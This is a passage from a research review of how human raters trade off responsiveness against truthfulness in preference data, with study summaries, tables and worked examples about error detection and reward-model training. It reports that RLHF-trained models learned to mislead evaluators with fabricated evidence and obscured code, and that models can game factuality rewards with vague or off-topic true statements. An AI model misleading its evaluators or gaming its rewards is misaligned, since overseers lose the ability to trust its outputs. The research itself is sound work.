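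These scores are hard to turn into weights for two reasons. First, Oh and colleagues calculated each score separately, so the score for responsiveness also includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany it, such as length. Second, τ can't be larger than the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the feature. If only 10% of pairs differed in accuracy and raters chose the accurate answer every time, accuracy would score just 0.1. The score therefore depends both on how much people care about a quality and on how often the answers in the dataset differed on it.

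The positive score for misleading facts in SHP-2 may reflect how GPT-4o labeled the answers rather than a liking among academics for being misled. GPT-4o was instructed to count assumptions about the user and medical, legal or financial advice as potentially misleading, and people who ask for advice may want such content. When Oh and colleagues checked a sample of answers, GPT-4o had judged responsiveness correctly in 90% of them, but its precision on individual misleading facts was only 70%. Under the prompt for mismatched facts, any detail that the post did not mention also counted as inaccurate, which makes sense for a summary but not for an answer that is supposed to add information.

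### Truth among many features

A regression can include more features at once. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether preference data teaches models to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, with each difference coded as −1, 0 or +1.

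Their regression assumed that most weights were close to zero and moved them away only as far as needed to fit the data. This assumption stops correlated features from taking large weights with opposite signs, but it also shrinks weights that are truly large. The most strongly correlated estimates were those for agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs. Their correlation was only −0.3, so the effects of different features were just slightly hard to separate.

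The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Other things being equal, truthful answers won more often, and so did answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest.

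The two findings may overlap, because a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will think an answer repeating it is accurate. In the regression, this rater's preference for accuracy counts as a preference for agreement.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found a much less favorable result for truthfulness. They collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers and ran a logistic regression on a sample of 5,074 from Chatbot Arena, Reddit, Stack Exchange and an earlier study of long answers. Automatic tools scored each answer on nine qualities. VeriScore rated factuality, and language models rated relevance, completeness, coherence and fluency.

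| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 |
| Completeness | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | 0.121 |
| Fluency | 0.092 |
| Factuality | 0.052 |
| Specificity | 0.042 |
| Grammar | −0.038 |
| Relevance | −0.308 |

Taken literally, the last row means that people prefer answers that don't address the question. Jahan and colleagues suggest that overly detailed answers score highly on relevance but people dislike them. The result may also be due to correlation between the relevance and completeness scores. An answer is "complete" if it addresses everything the question asks and "relevant" if it directly addresses the question, so the definitions overlap, and a regression can easily give one too much weight and the other too little. The sum of their weights is more reliable, and it is only 0.10, about twice the weight on factuality. This study is therefore weak evidence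 that responsiveness matters far more than truth, even though completeness alone has nearly eight times the weight of factuality.

The factuality score, VeriScore, counts claims, so a long answer's score barely drops when the claim that answers the question is wrong. If raters mainly notice whether that claim is right, the overall share of true claims will be a weak predictor of their choices. Researchers could test this with the existing labels by separately scoring the claim that answers the question.

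### When raters judge truth themselves

The largest weight on truth comes from *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025), in which the same people rated both accuracy and overall quality. The study used 300 ELI5 questions, each with two answers by people and two by ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 answers, with ten web pages available for checking facts.

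Raters scored factuality and overall acceptability from 0 to 3. They scored the amount of information as −1 (not enough), 0 (sufficient) or 1 (too much), and formality on the same scale. Kamoda and colleagues then used a regression to predict acceptability from how far each of the other three ratings was from its ideal value. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the acceptability ratings of answers not used to fit the regression.

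| Quality | Loss of acceptability from best to worst rating |
|---|---|
| Factuality | 2.05 |
| Amount of information | 0.74 |
| Formality | 0.34 |

Factuality has nearly three times the weight of the amount of information when we compare whole scales, but slightly less weight when we compare single steps. Going from best to worst in factuality subtracts 2.05 points over three steps, or 0.68 points per step. The information scale has only one step, and giving too much or too little information subtracts 0.74 points.

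The study also provides little evidence about responsiveness. It had no rating for relevance, and its measure of the amount of information is only a partial substitute, because an answer that says too much scores as badly as one that says too little. Nearly all the answers were real attempts at the question, so responsiveness could not vary much.

A halo effect could have inflated the weight on factuality. Workers who liked an answer may have rated its facts more generously, which would appear in the regression as a preference for facts. ChatGPT's answers also scored higher than the human answers on both factuality (about 2.5 compared with 1.8) and acceptability (2.4 compared with 1.3), so any other advantage they had, such as being easier to follow, would also raise the weight on factuality.

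Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people don't care about truth, because these workers could check the answers and rarely accepted one they thought was inaccurate.

### Stated and revealed priorities

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the two using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important seven qualities were to them. They then had conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, produced by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people.

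When asked in general terms, participants rated responsiveness and truth as almost equally important. The average importance rating was 89.6 for "helpful and relevant" answers and 88.7 for "factual and informative" ones.

To find out what participants rewarded, Chen and colleagues computed 12 features from the text of each answer. Their regression compared answers within the same conversation, which removes differences between prompts and between generous and strict raters. It also controlled for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each of six features.

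| Feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer phrases | −2.14 |

Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association. Similarity to the prompt is the feature closest to responsiveness. A language model represents the prompt and the answer as lists of numbers, and the feature measures how close the two lists are. It measures responsiveness only roughly, because an answer that gives the Matterhorn's location would also be close to a question about its height.

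In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher than in other conversations, the weight on similarity to the prompt was 1.43 points lower, and the penalty for refusal phrases was 1.18 points smaller. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the weights on length, similarity and refusal phrases kept the same signs but shrank to 1.84, 1.12 and −0.81.

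**None of these features measures truth.** The one intended to match "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, leaving out capitals that only begin a sentence. "The Matterhorn is 4,478 metres tall" and "The Matterhorn is 4,874 metres tall" get the same score, though only the first is correct. The study therefore can't show how much participants valued accuracy, or how they weighed it against responsiveness.

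After each conversation, participants rated how factual their chosen answer was. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual, and length was more closely related to these ratings than any of the other 11 features were. The density of numbers and names had almost no relationship with them. Some of the 5.56 points for length may therefore come from participants wanting true answers and mistaking length for a sign of truth. A regression that includes length but no measure of perceived accuracy would attribute this effect entirely to length.

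Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said a quality was important to them also rewarded it more. Using the text features, they found no reliable link. For each standard deviation of stated priority, the weight on the matching feature rose by an average of 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the text features with other people's perceptions. For each model, they calculated how factual, helpful, creative and so on its answers had seemed to other participants. People who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to the models that others saw as strong in it. The average effect was 0.85 points (standard error 0.23), and the effect for factuality was 0.71. The effect disappeared when they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

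People's stated priorities are therefore related to their ratings, and a study that used only the text features would have missed this. But the agreement is between one person's priorities and other people's perceptions. If everyone mistakes long answers for factual ones, someone who cares about facts will favour models that give long answers, and their stated and revealed priorities will match even if nobody has checked the facts.

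More concrete statements were better predictors. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight when rating answers. Developers who want to know how a user feels about vague answers or admissions of ignorance would probably learn more by asking about those than by asking whether the user values accuracy.

Individual weights can also differ widely from the average. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. It was nearly impossible to tell which ones, because participants had a median of only six conversations. Weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of just 0.02. Estimating a trade-off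 weight for each rater will require far more judgments per person.

### Why the studies disagree

The numbers in the table use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Data | Who scored truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 5,000 pairs of summaries | GPT-4, using the original post | Matching the post's purpose ranks first and having no invented facts seventh, but many invented facts is the worst feature |
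| Sharma and colleagues | 15,000 pairs of chat answers | GPT-4 | Truth is rewarded, and so is agreement with the user |
| Oh and colleagues | WebGPT and SHP-2 | GPT-4o | Answering the question: 0.36 and 0.25. Facts that don't match the source: −0.14 and −0.07 |
| Jahan and colleagues | 5,074 pairs of long answers | VeriScore | Completeness 0.41, relevance −0.31, factuality 0.05 |
| Kamoda and colleagues | 1,200 long answers | The raters, with web pages | Factuality 2.05, amount of information 0.74 |
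| Chen and colleagues | 29,347 rated answers | Nobody | Length 5.56, similarity to the prompt 3.69 |

Truth has its largest weight in the one study where the raters scored it themselves. We would expect this even if all the raters had the same values, because a halo effect raises the weight when the same person gives both ratings, and random scoring errors lower it when a model scores truth.

The studies also use different measures of accuracy in their regressions. The crowdworkers rated perceived accuracy, while VeriScore is meant to measure actual accuracy. Suppose raters have a w_T of 2, but a full step in actual accuracy changes perceived accuracy by only 0.3 steps. A regression on perceived accuracy gives a weight of 2, and one on actual accuracy gives 2·0.3 = 0.6. The higher weight describes what raters value, and the lower one describes what a model learns from their labels. A low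 weight on actual accuracy can't show by itself whether raters failed to notice errors or didn't mind them.

The task also matters, because readers can check a summary against the original post but have no such source for an answer to why the sky is blue. On an advice forum, many good answers are opinions that are neither true nor false. Responsiveness also means different things across the studies, from serving the same purpose as a post to using words similar to those in a prompt.

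The mix of errors in a dataset affects both the size and the precision of the estimated weights. Raters in PRIMEAPE saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs, and such pairs add nothing to an estimate of w_T. If a tenth of the pairs differ in truthfulness, the standard error of w_T is about 3.2 times what it would be if all of them did. Serious errors probably affect preferences more than small ones, so a dataset full of wrong dates will yield a lower estimate of w_T than one full of dangerous medical advice.

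These studies suggest that raters usually reward responsiveness and penalise errors they can see, but they don't support any particular trade-off weight. Existing data could still provide one if analysts concentrated on crossed pairs, in which one answer is more responsive and the other more truthful. A model can search a large dataset for pairs that seem crossed, but people must then check them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pairs are crossed, and that the model flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag 90 crossed pairs and 90 ordinary ones. Checking 400 flagged pairs by hand would therefore leave about 200 that are really crossed, just enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. The answers in those pairs would still differ in length and style, so the regression would have to allow for both.

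## Telling indifference to truth from failure to notice errors

Raters may pick a false answer because they don't mind the error or because they never noticed it. Suppose that two raters, Ada and Ben, compare many pairs like the right and wrong heights of the Matterhorn, in which both answers address the question but only one is true. Ada notices 30% of the errors. When she notices one, she picks the true answer 90% of the time, and otherwise she picks at random. Her share of true choices is

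0.3·0.9 + 0.7·0.5 = 0.62

Ben notices every error but minds errors much less than Ada does. Both pick the true answer 62% of the time, so their labels look the same however many we collect. If someone tells them which answer is false before they choose, Ada picks the true one 90% of the time and Ben still picks it 62% of the time.

### The detection model and its test

Let d be the share of errors a rater notices, q the chance that the rater picks the true answer when aware of the error, and p the share of true choices in ordinary labels. Then

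p = d·q + (1 − d)·0.5 = 0.5 + d·(q − 0.5)

Ordinary labels reveal only p. A p of 62% fits a rater who notices 24% of errors and never tolerates one, a rater like Ben, and everyone in between. Labels from raters who know which answer is false reveal q, and d follows:

d = (p − 0.5) / (q − 0.5)

This gives 0.12/0.4 = 0.3 for Ada and 0.12/0.12 = 1 for Ben. The two answers are equally responsive, so q = σ(w_T). Ada's weight on truth is therefore 2.2 and Ben's is 0.49, whereas ordinary labels would suggest 0.49 for both.

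The test is therefore to show fact-check labels to a random half of the raters and compare the two halves. About 33 independent judgments per group are enough to distinguish 62% from 90%. Estimating the detection rate, d, takes many more. Even with 200 judgments per group, the 95% interval for Ada's detection rate would be about 13% to 47%. If q is close to 0.5, the test can't estimate d, because people who don't care about errors choose the same way whether or not they notice them.

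Several complications affect how to read the result:

- **Crossed pairs.** A rater who misses the error in a crossed pair doesn't choose at random, but goes by responsiveness. Suppose Ada's w_R is 2. Told that the wrong height is false, she prefers the right date 55% of the time, since σ(2.2 − 2) ≈ 0.55. If she misses the error, she prefers the date only 12% of the time. With d = 0.3, she picks the wrong height in 75% of ordinary choices. An analyst who assumed that she noticed every error would put her trade-off weight at 0.45 instead of 1.1.
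- **False alarms.** Raters sometimes take the true answer for the false one. If this happens in a share f of pairs, d − f replaces d in the formula. A rater with f = d picks the true answer half the time, however much they care, and one with f above d usually picks the false one.
- **Mixed groups.** Suppose half the raters notice 50% of errors and have a q of 0.9, while the others notice 10% and don't care. Then p is 60% and q averages 70%, so the formula gives d = 0.5, although the average rater notices only 30%. The test estimates how often errors are noticed by the people who would act on them.
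- **Attention.** A fact-check label also reminds raters that truth matters, which could raise q. A third group could see the warning "One of these answers contains an error", without learning which. Any change in their choices would come from looking harder, not from being told.

The test is still needed when raters can choose a tie. Raters who miss an error will often call two equally responsive answers a tie, but so will raters who notice the error and don't mind it.

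### What crowdworkers miss

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score answers for overall quality and another mark specific errors. Refusals lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less. A second experiment suggests that raters missed most of the errors, so the smaller effect of factual errors may not reflect indifference to truth.

In that experiment, hidden instructions made models write in a cautious, assertive, simple or complex style. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error or going off topic.

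| Style | False: crowdworkers | False: researchers | Off topic: crowdworkers | Off topic: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 5.0% | 3.4% |

The crowdworkers marked cautious answers as false three times as often as assertive ones, although, according to the researchers, the assertive answers were false twice as often. Complexity had little effect on the crowdworkers' marks.

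For normal answers, the crowdworkers marked factual errors at 21% of the researchers' rate. Individual raters probably did somewhat better, because in the first experiment the researchers combined about four people's marks by majority, which discards an error that only one person spotted. If the second experiment used the same rule, and if raters worked independently and made no false alarms, 21% corresponds to an individual detection rate of about 30%, the same as Ada's. Under the same assumptions, the individual rate is about 55% for cautious answers and 18% for assertive ones. These estimates are rough, because the researchers marked only about 60 answers in each style and found between 6 and 15 false ones.

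The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour. This suggests that they spent under three minutes marking seven kinds of error in two answers, which is too little time for most people to check many facts.

Raters can miss an error even when finding it requires no research. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of rating tasks with long inputs, only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check that was meant to be simple and visible. The researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing.

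### Answers that become more convincing

How often a rater catches errors also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's output before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 evaluators read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

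| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | All judgments wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate after training, but people approved their outputs more often. Indifference is an unlikely explanation because evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance, which means that the arguments persuaded people that the wrong answer was right, rather than just hiding errors, so f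 was greater than d.

After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read while passing the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to be the cause.

The time limit makes the question task unusually hard. A passage of about 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, five times as long as the evaluators had. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' skill, so we don't know how much more of either would have helped. The human judgments behind the first reward came from people working without a time limit, so giving labelers more time was not enough. The models were also small by today's standards. Still, a detection rate measured on one model's answers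 may be too high for the next model, especially if developers trained it on the same raters' labels.

### Citations that people don't open

Citations can make an unsupported answer look reliable, though they should also make errors easier to find. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models that search the web. For around 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry regression, the number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

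We can't tell from these votes whether users failed to notice the irrelevant citations or noticed and didn't mind. The analysis is also correlational, and answers with many citations may differ in other ways, such as length.

An experiment that recorded whether people checked citations provides some evidence that they fail to notice errors, rather than being indifferent to truth. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones.

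Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the rest, they could not know whether the link was relevant. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

### Experts and extra raters

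Expertise helps less than expected when the answers are long and technical. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known verdicts among the others and made full payment depend on passing these tests.

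The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the errors, or 28% to 47%. The test included only 15 reports, probably from about five specialists, so the exact rate could be quite different in another group. But these people knew the subject, expected hidden tests and had money at stake, and they still missed many errors.

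Adding raters helps only if they miss different errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6%. If every rating had an independent 75% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that most people misjudge some of the same sentences, and adding more raters would not correct those errors.

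### Checking aids that help and aids that mislead

An AI fact-checker can supply evidence that a rater wouldn't have found. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised accuracy to 89.3%.

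Showing people the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the difficult sentences. People who also saw the fact-checker's explanations, verdicts and confidence relied on it too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more leading aids began to make their judgments worse. An aid that helps new raters therefore needs testing again on experienced ones.

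Huang and colleagues showed their specialists an AI system's verdicts and evidence, and the specialists mostly used them well. The first-round results show which errors this checking could correct.

| Specialist at first | AI system | Claims | Correct after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |

The specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, and reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger systems. Some of the later improvement may come from seeing the same claims again. The aid helped the specialists correct 32 claims and misled them on four, but it didn't help with errors that both it and the specialists had missed. If raters and their fact-checker miss the same kinds of errors, their agreement is no evidence that an answer is true.

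The contrast between these studies fits an argument from *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions only if they make the AI's advice easy to verify. A specialist can compare the evidence with what they know of the field, but a crowdworker may have only the explanation. The full title of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) adds "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong".

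Explanations seem safer when people can see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), crowdworkers could read the source documents, and explanations that pointed to specific passages did not make them rely more on wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants in the same study who relied heavily on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more. An explanation that quotes only the passages supporting its answer could still mislead people, so raters should be able to open the whole source.

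### Missing that an answer is off the question

People can also fail to notice that an answer doesn't address the question. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed people a mock political debate. All viewers heard a speaker give the same answer about health care, but some heard it after a question about health care and others after one about illegal drugs. Viewers then tried to identify the question from four options. The table covers only the viewers who heard the drugs question.

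| Study | What viewers had to go on | Identified the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told to notice how much they liked the speakers | 25% |
| 1 | No particular instruction | 39% |
| 1 | Told to notice whether speakers answered the question | 69% |
| 4 | Question not on screen | 39% |
| 4 | Question on screen during the answer | 88% |

Guessing evenly among the options would give 25%, so even these rates may overstate how many viewers remembered the question. In the group without instructions, as few as 19% may have remembered it rather than guessed. Many who forgot it chose health care, as if the speaker had answered the question asked.

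Listeners noticed a mismatch more easily when the answer was further from the question. In another study, 54% of listeners identified the question about drugs, and 70% identified the one about the War on Terror. They also rated the speaker lower after the War on Terror question, especially if they remembered it (a correlation of −0.49).

When the question was about drugs, however, remembering it made no difference to the rating (0.08). Listeners who knew the speaker had changed the subject didn't seem to mind, perhaps because drugs and health care are related. This looks like indifference to a small departure from the question, in addition to failure to notice it. Distinguishing the two requires the same kind of test as for truth. Researchers would tell half the raters which question each answer addresses and see whether their choices change.

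Style can also matter more than responsiveness. On a scale from 1 to 6, viewers rated the speaker 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question and 2.78 for a halting answer to the right one.

### Is responsiveness easier to see than truth?

Hosking and colleagues' study gives some support to the common claim that readers can tell from the text alone whether an answer is responsive, but not whether it is true. Among normal answers, crowdworkers marked 62% as many off-topic as the researchers did, but only 21% as many false. They also rated an answer to a completely different prompt below a normal answer more than 97% of the time. When Rogers and Norton gave 48 people the health-care answer in writing, 94% identified the question it fitted.

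But visible information doesn't help a rater who isn't looking for it, as the viewers of the debate show. Responsiveness also depends partly on the intention behind a prompt, which, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote it knows. When three experts judged 100 of the users' comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Omissions are also hard to notice. A rater who knows little about medicine may not realise that an answer about a drug leaves out half of its common side effects.

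Readers can spot some falsehoods without research, however. For example, an answer that names two different films as an actor's debut must be wrong about at least one. The claim is therefore a useful rule for short, clear questions, but a poor one for vague requests and specialist subjects.

The cost of checking differs more clearly. The times below come from different tasks, so they show only the rough scale.

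| Task | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two long answers on seven criteria, without checking facts | under 2 minutes | Gienapp and colleagues |
| Check one sentence online | 2.4 minutes | Jain and colleagues |
| Compare two answers on five criteria, with fact-checking | 12 minutes | Mikhailov and colleagues |
| Check one claim in a research report | about 25 minutes | Huang and colleagues |

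The last figure is the 400 expert-hours behind the whole dataset divided by its 944 claims, and it includes the repeated checks. Even at 2.4 minutes a sentence, checking the four sentences of the long Matterhorn answer takes about ten minutes, and ratings made at that speed were right only three times in four. Checking only the sentence with the height takes a quarter as long and covers the claim the asker cares about most.

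### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

An employer who chooses the wrong remedy can waste most of the money spent on it. If Ada's employer persuades her never to tolerate an error she has noticed, her share of true choices rises only from 62% to 65%. Doubling her detection rate to 60% instead would raise that share to 74%. Better detection would not change Ben's share, because he already notices every error.

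| Result of the test | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the true answer much more often with fact-check labels | They miss errors | Provide evidence, more time or relevant expertise |
| They often choose the false answer even with the labels | They tolerate errors | Tell them how much truth should count, or accept the labels as their preference |
| They prefer the false answer without the labels but not with them | They mistake something else for truth | Have them check facts before comparing answers |
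| They reject an off-question answer only once told what question it addresses | They miss the change of question | Keep the exact question beside the answers |

When raters miss errors, asking them to care more about truth will help only if it makes them look harder. It may do so to some extent, since Hosking and colleagues found that people who had to mark errors gave overall scores more closely related to those errors. But raters who don't look up a height won't recognise that it is wrong, whatever their instructions. For long factual answers, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI raters with fact-checking tools agreed with the correct verdicts more often than human raters did. A developer may therefore do better to have a model check facts and people judge the rest.

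When raters tolerate errors, a developer can add a rule about accuracy to their instructions, unless the aim is to learn what raters prefer. A person may have good reason to accept a small error in an otherwise better answer. Tolerance can also depend on the alternative. Most participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* chose a known falsehood over an admission of ignorance, but they might not have chosen it over a true answer.

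When raters mistake confident wording or a long list of citations for truth, telling them to give truth more weight makes their choices worse. The same may apply to length, which participants in PRISM associated with factual answers. Experiments can remove these cues by using matched pairs, but real answers will still differ in them, so the facts need to be checked before ordinary rating work.

When raters fail to notice that an answer addresses a different question from the one asked, the problem is easy to fix. The interface can keep the question in view, and raters can write down what each answer addresses before they compare the answers. The interface should show the user's exact words, since a summary such as "the Matterhorn" would make an answer about the first ascent look responsive to a question about height.

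Developers can monitor these problems by mixing answer pairs with known errors, unannounced, into ordinary rating work and showing fact-check labels on a random half of those pairs. The pairs should include new errors from the current model as well as planted ones, because planted errors may be easier to notice than errors that remain after training on raters' approval.

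## Using the separated labels to train and test models

Most developers train on one label per pair, so the reward model has to learn which qualities the raters were rewarding from their overall choices. Separate labels let a developer decide how much each quality should count, then test whether the trained model weights them that way.

### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

Raters like Ada, who notice 30% of errors, pick the right height of the Matterhorn over the wrong one 62% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices learns a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. Suppose that the same raters, shown two correct answers, pick a flat statement over a hedged one 70% of the time. That adds a gap of ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 for confident wording. If the two effects simply add up, the scores relative to the best answer are:

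| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "It is 4,478 metres tall." | 0 |
| "It is 4,874 metres tall." | −0.49 |
| "I believe it is about 4,478 metres, but I am not certain." | −0.85 |
| "I believe it is about 4,874 metres, but I am not certain." | −1.34 |

The confident wrong height scores 0.36 points higher than the hedged correct one, which gives it a predicted 59% chance of being chosen by raters. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to state a height without hedging, however unsure it is, because even a wrong unhedged answer scores higher than a correct hedged one.

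If Ada noticed 60% of errors, the gap for truth would grow to 1.05, and the right height with a hedge would score higher than the wrong height stated confidently. But dropping the hedge from any answer would still raise the language model's score by 0.85 points. The reward model can also apply the gap for truth only when it can identify the correct height. Otherwise, it scores the two heights the same and only the wording makes a difference.

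Reward models can also favour features that people don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, on their matched pairs, jargon, vagueness and three other features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. On the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with most people more than half the time. Favouring vagueness is a particular problem for truthfulness, because a vague answer contains little that anyone could show to be false. Further training on pairs that mark the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse reduced the average disagreement over all five features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

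### Separate reward models with chosen weights

An early alternative was to train one reward model for each kind of fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; claims that the supplied documents contradicted or didn't support; and missing information. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark, then trained the language model using a weighted sum of the three scores.

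Marking faults took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, and the marks were easier for a reward model to predict. The three specialised models agreed with people's judgments 70%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 57% for a reward model trained on overall preferences. The table gives the shares of text that the specialised models judged free of faults. Human evaluators found a similar pattern.

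| Training | Free of irrelevance and repetition | Free of factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51% | 75% |
| Overall preferences | 48% | 78% |
| Separate rewards | 51% | 82% |

Wu and colleagues then changed only the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Free of irrelevance and repetition | Free of factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% |

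Factual accuracy rose by ten points although the weight on its reward stayed at 0.5. When the relevance reward had less weight, the model wrote longer answers and copied more from the documents, which is a safe way to add correct sentences. But more than 80% of the factual errors that people marked were in direct answers to the question, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the added text, without the direct answers being any more reliable. With no relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer and only 25% of the text was free of irrelevance and repetition.

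These results come from a small model that is long out of date, but developers who choose weights still have to check how the trained model behaves, because one weight can affect both responsiveness and truthfulness.

### Leaving truth to an automated checker

People are better suited to judging responsiveness than to checking thousands of facts, so a developer can divide the work:

1. Raters judge responsiveness, and a reward model learns from those labels alone.
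2. During training, software checks each new answer claim by claim.
3. The developer combines the two scores by a stated rule.

Some published systems come close to this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference reward model to automated rewards for factual accuracy, to keep answers readable and of the quality people like. But a reward model trained on general preferences may again reward confident wording, so the raters' labels in step 1 should cover only responsiveness.

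The second score isn't enough on its own. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model can raise its factual precision by saying very little or by reciting true facts about something else. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

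Their reward is meant to prevent both:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards detail. The third, weighted by μ, rewards relevance, where B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model and 0 if not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

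Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward and tested each on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
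| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
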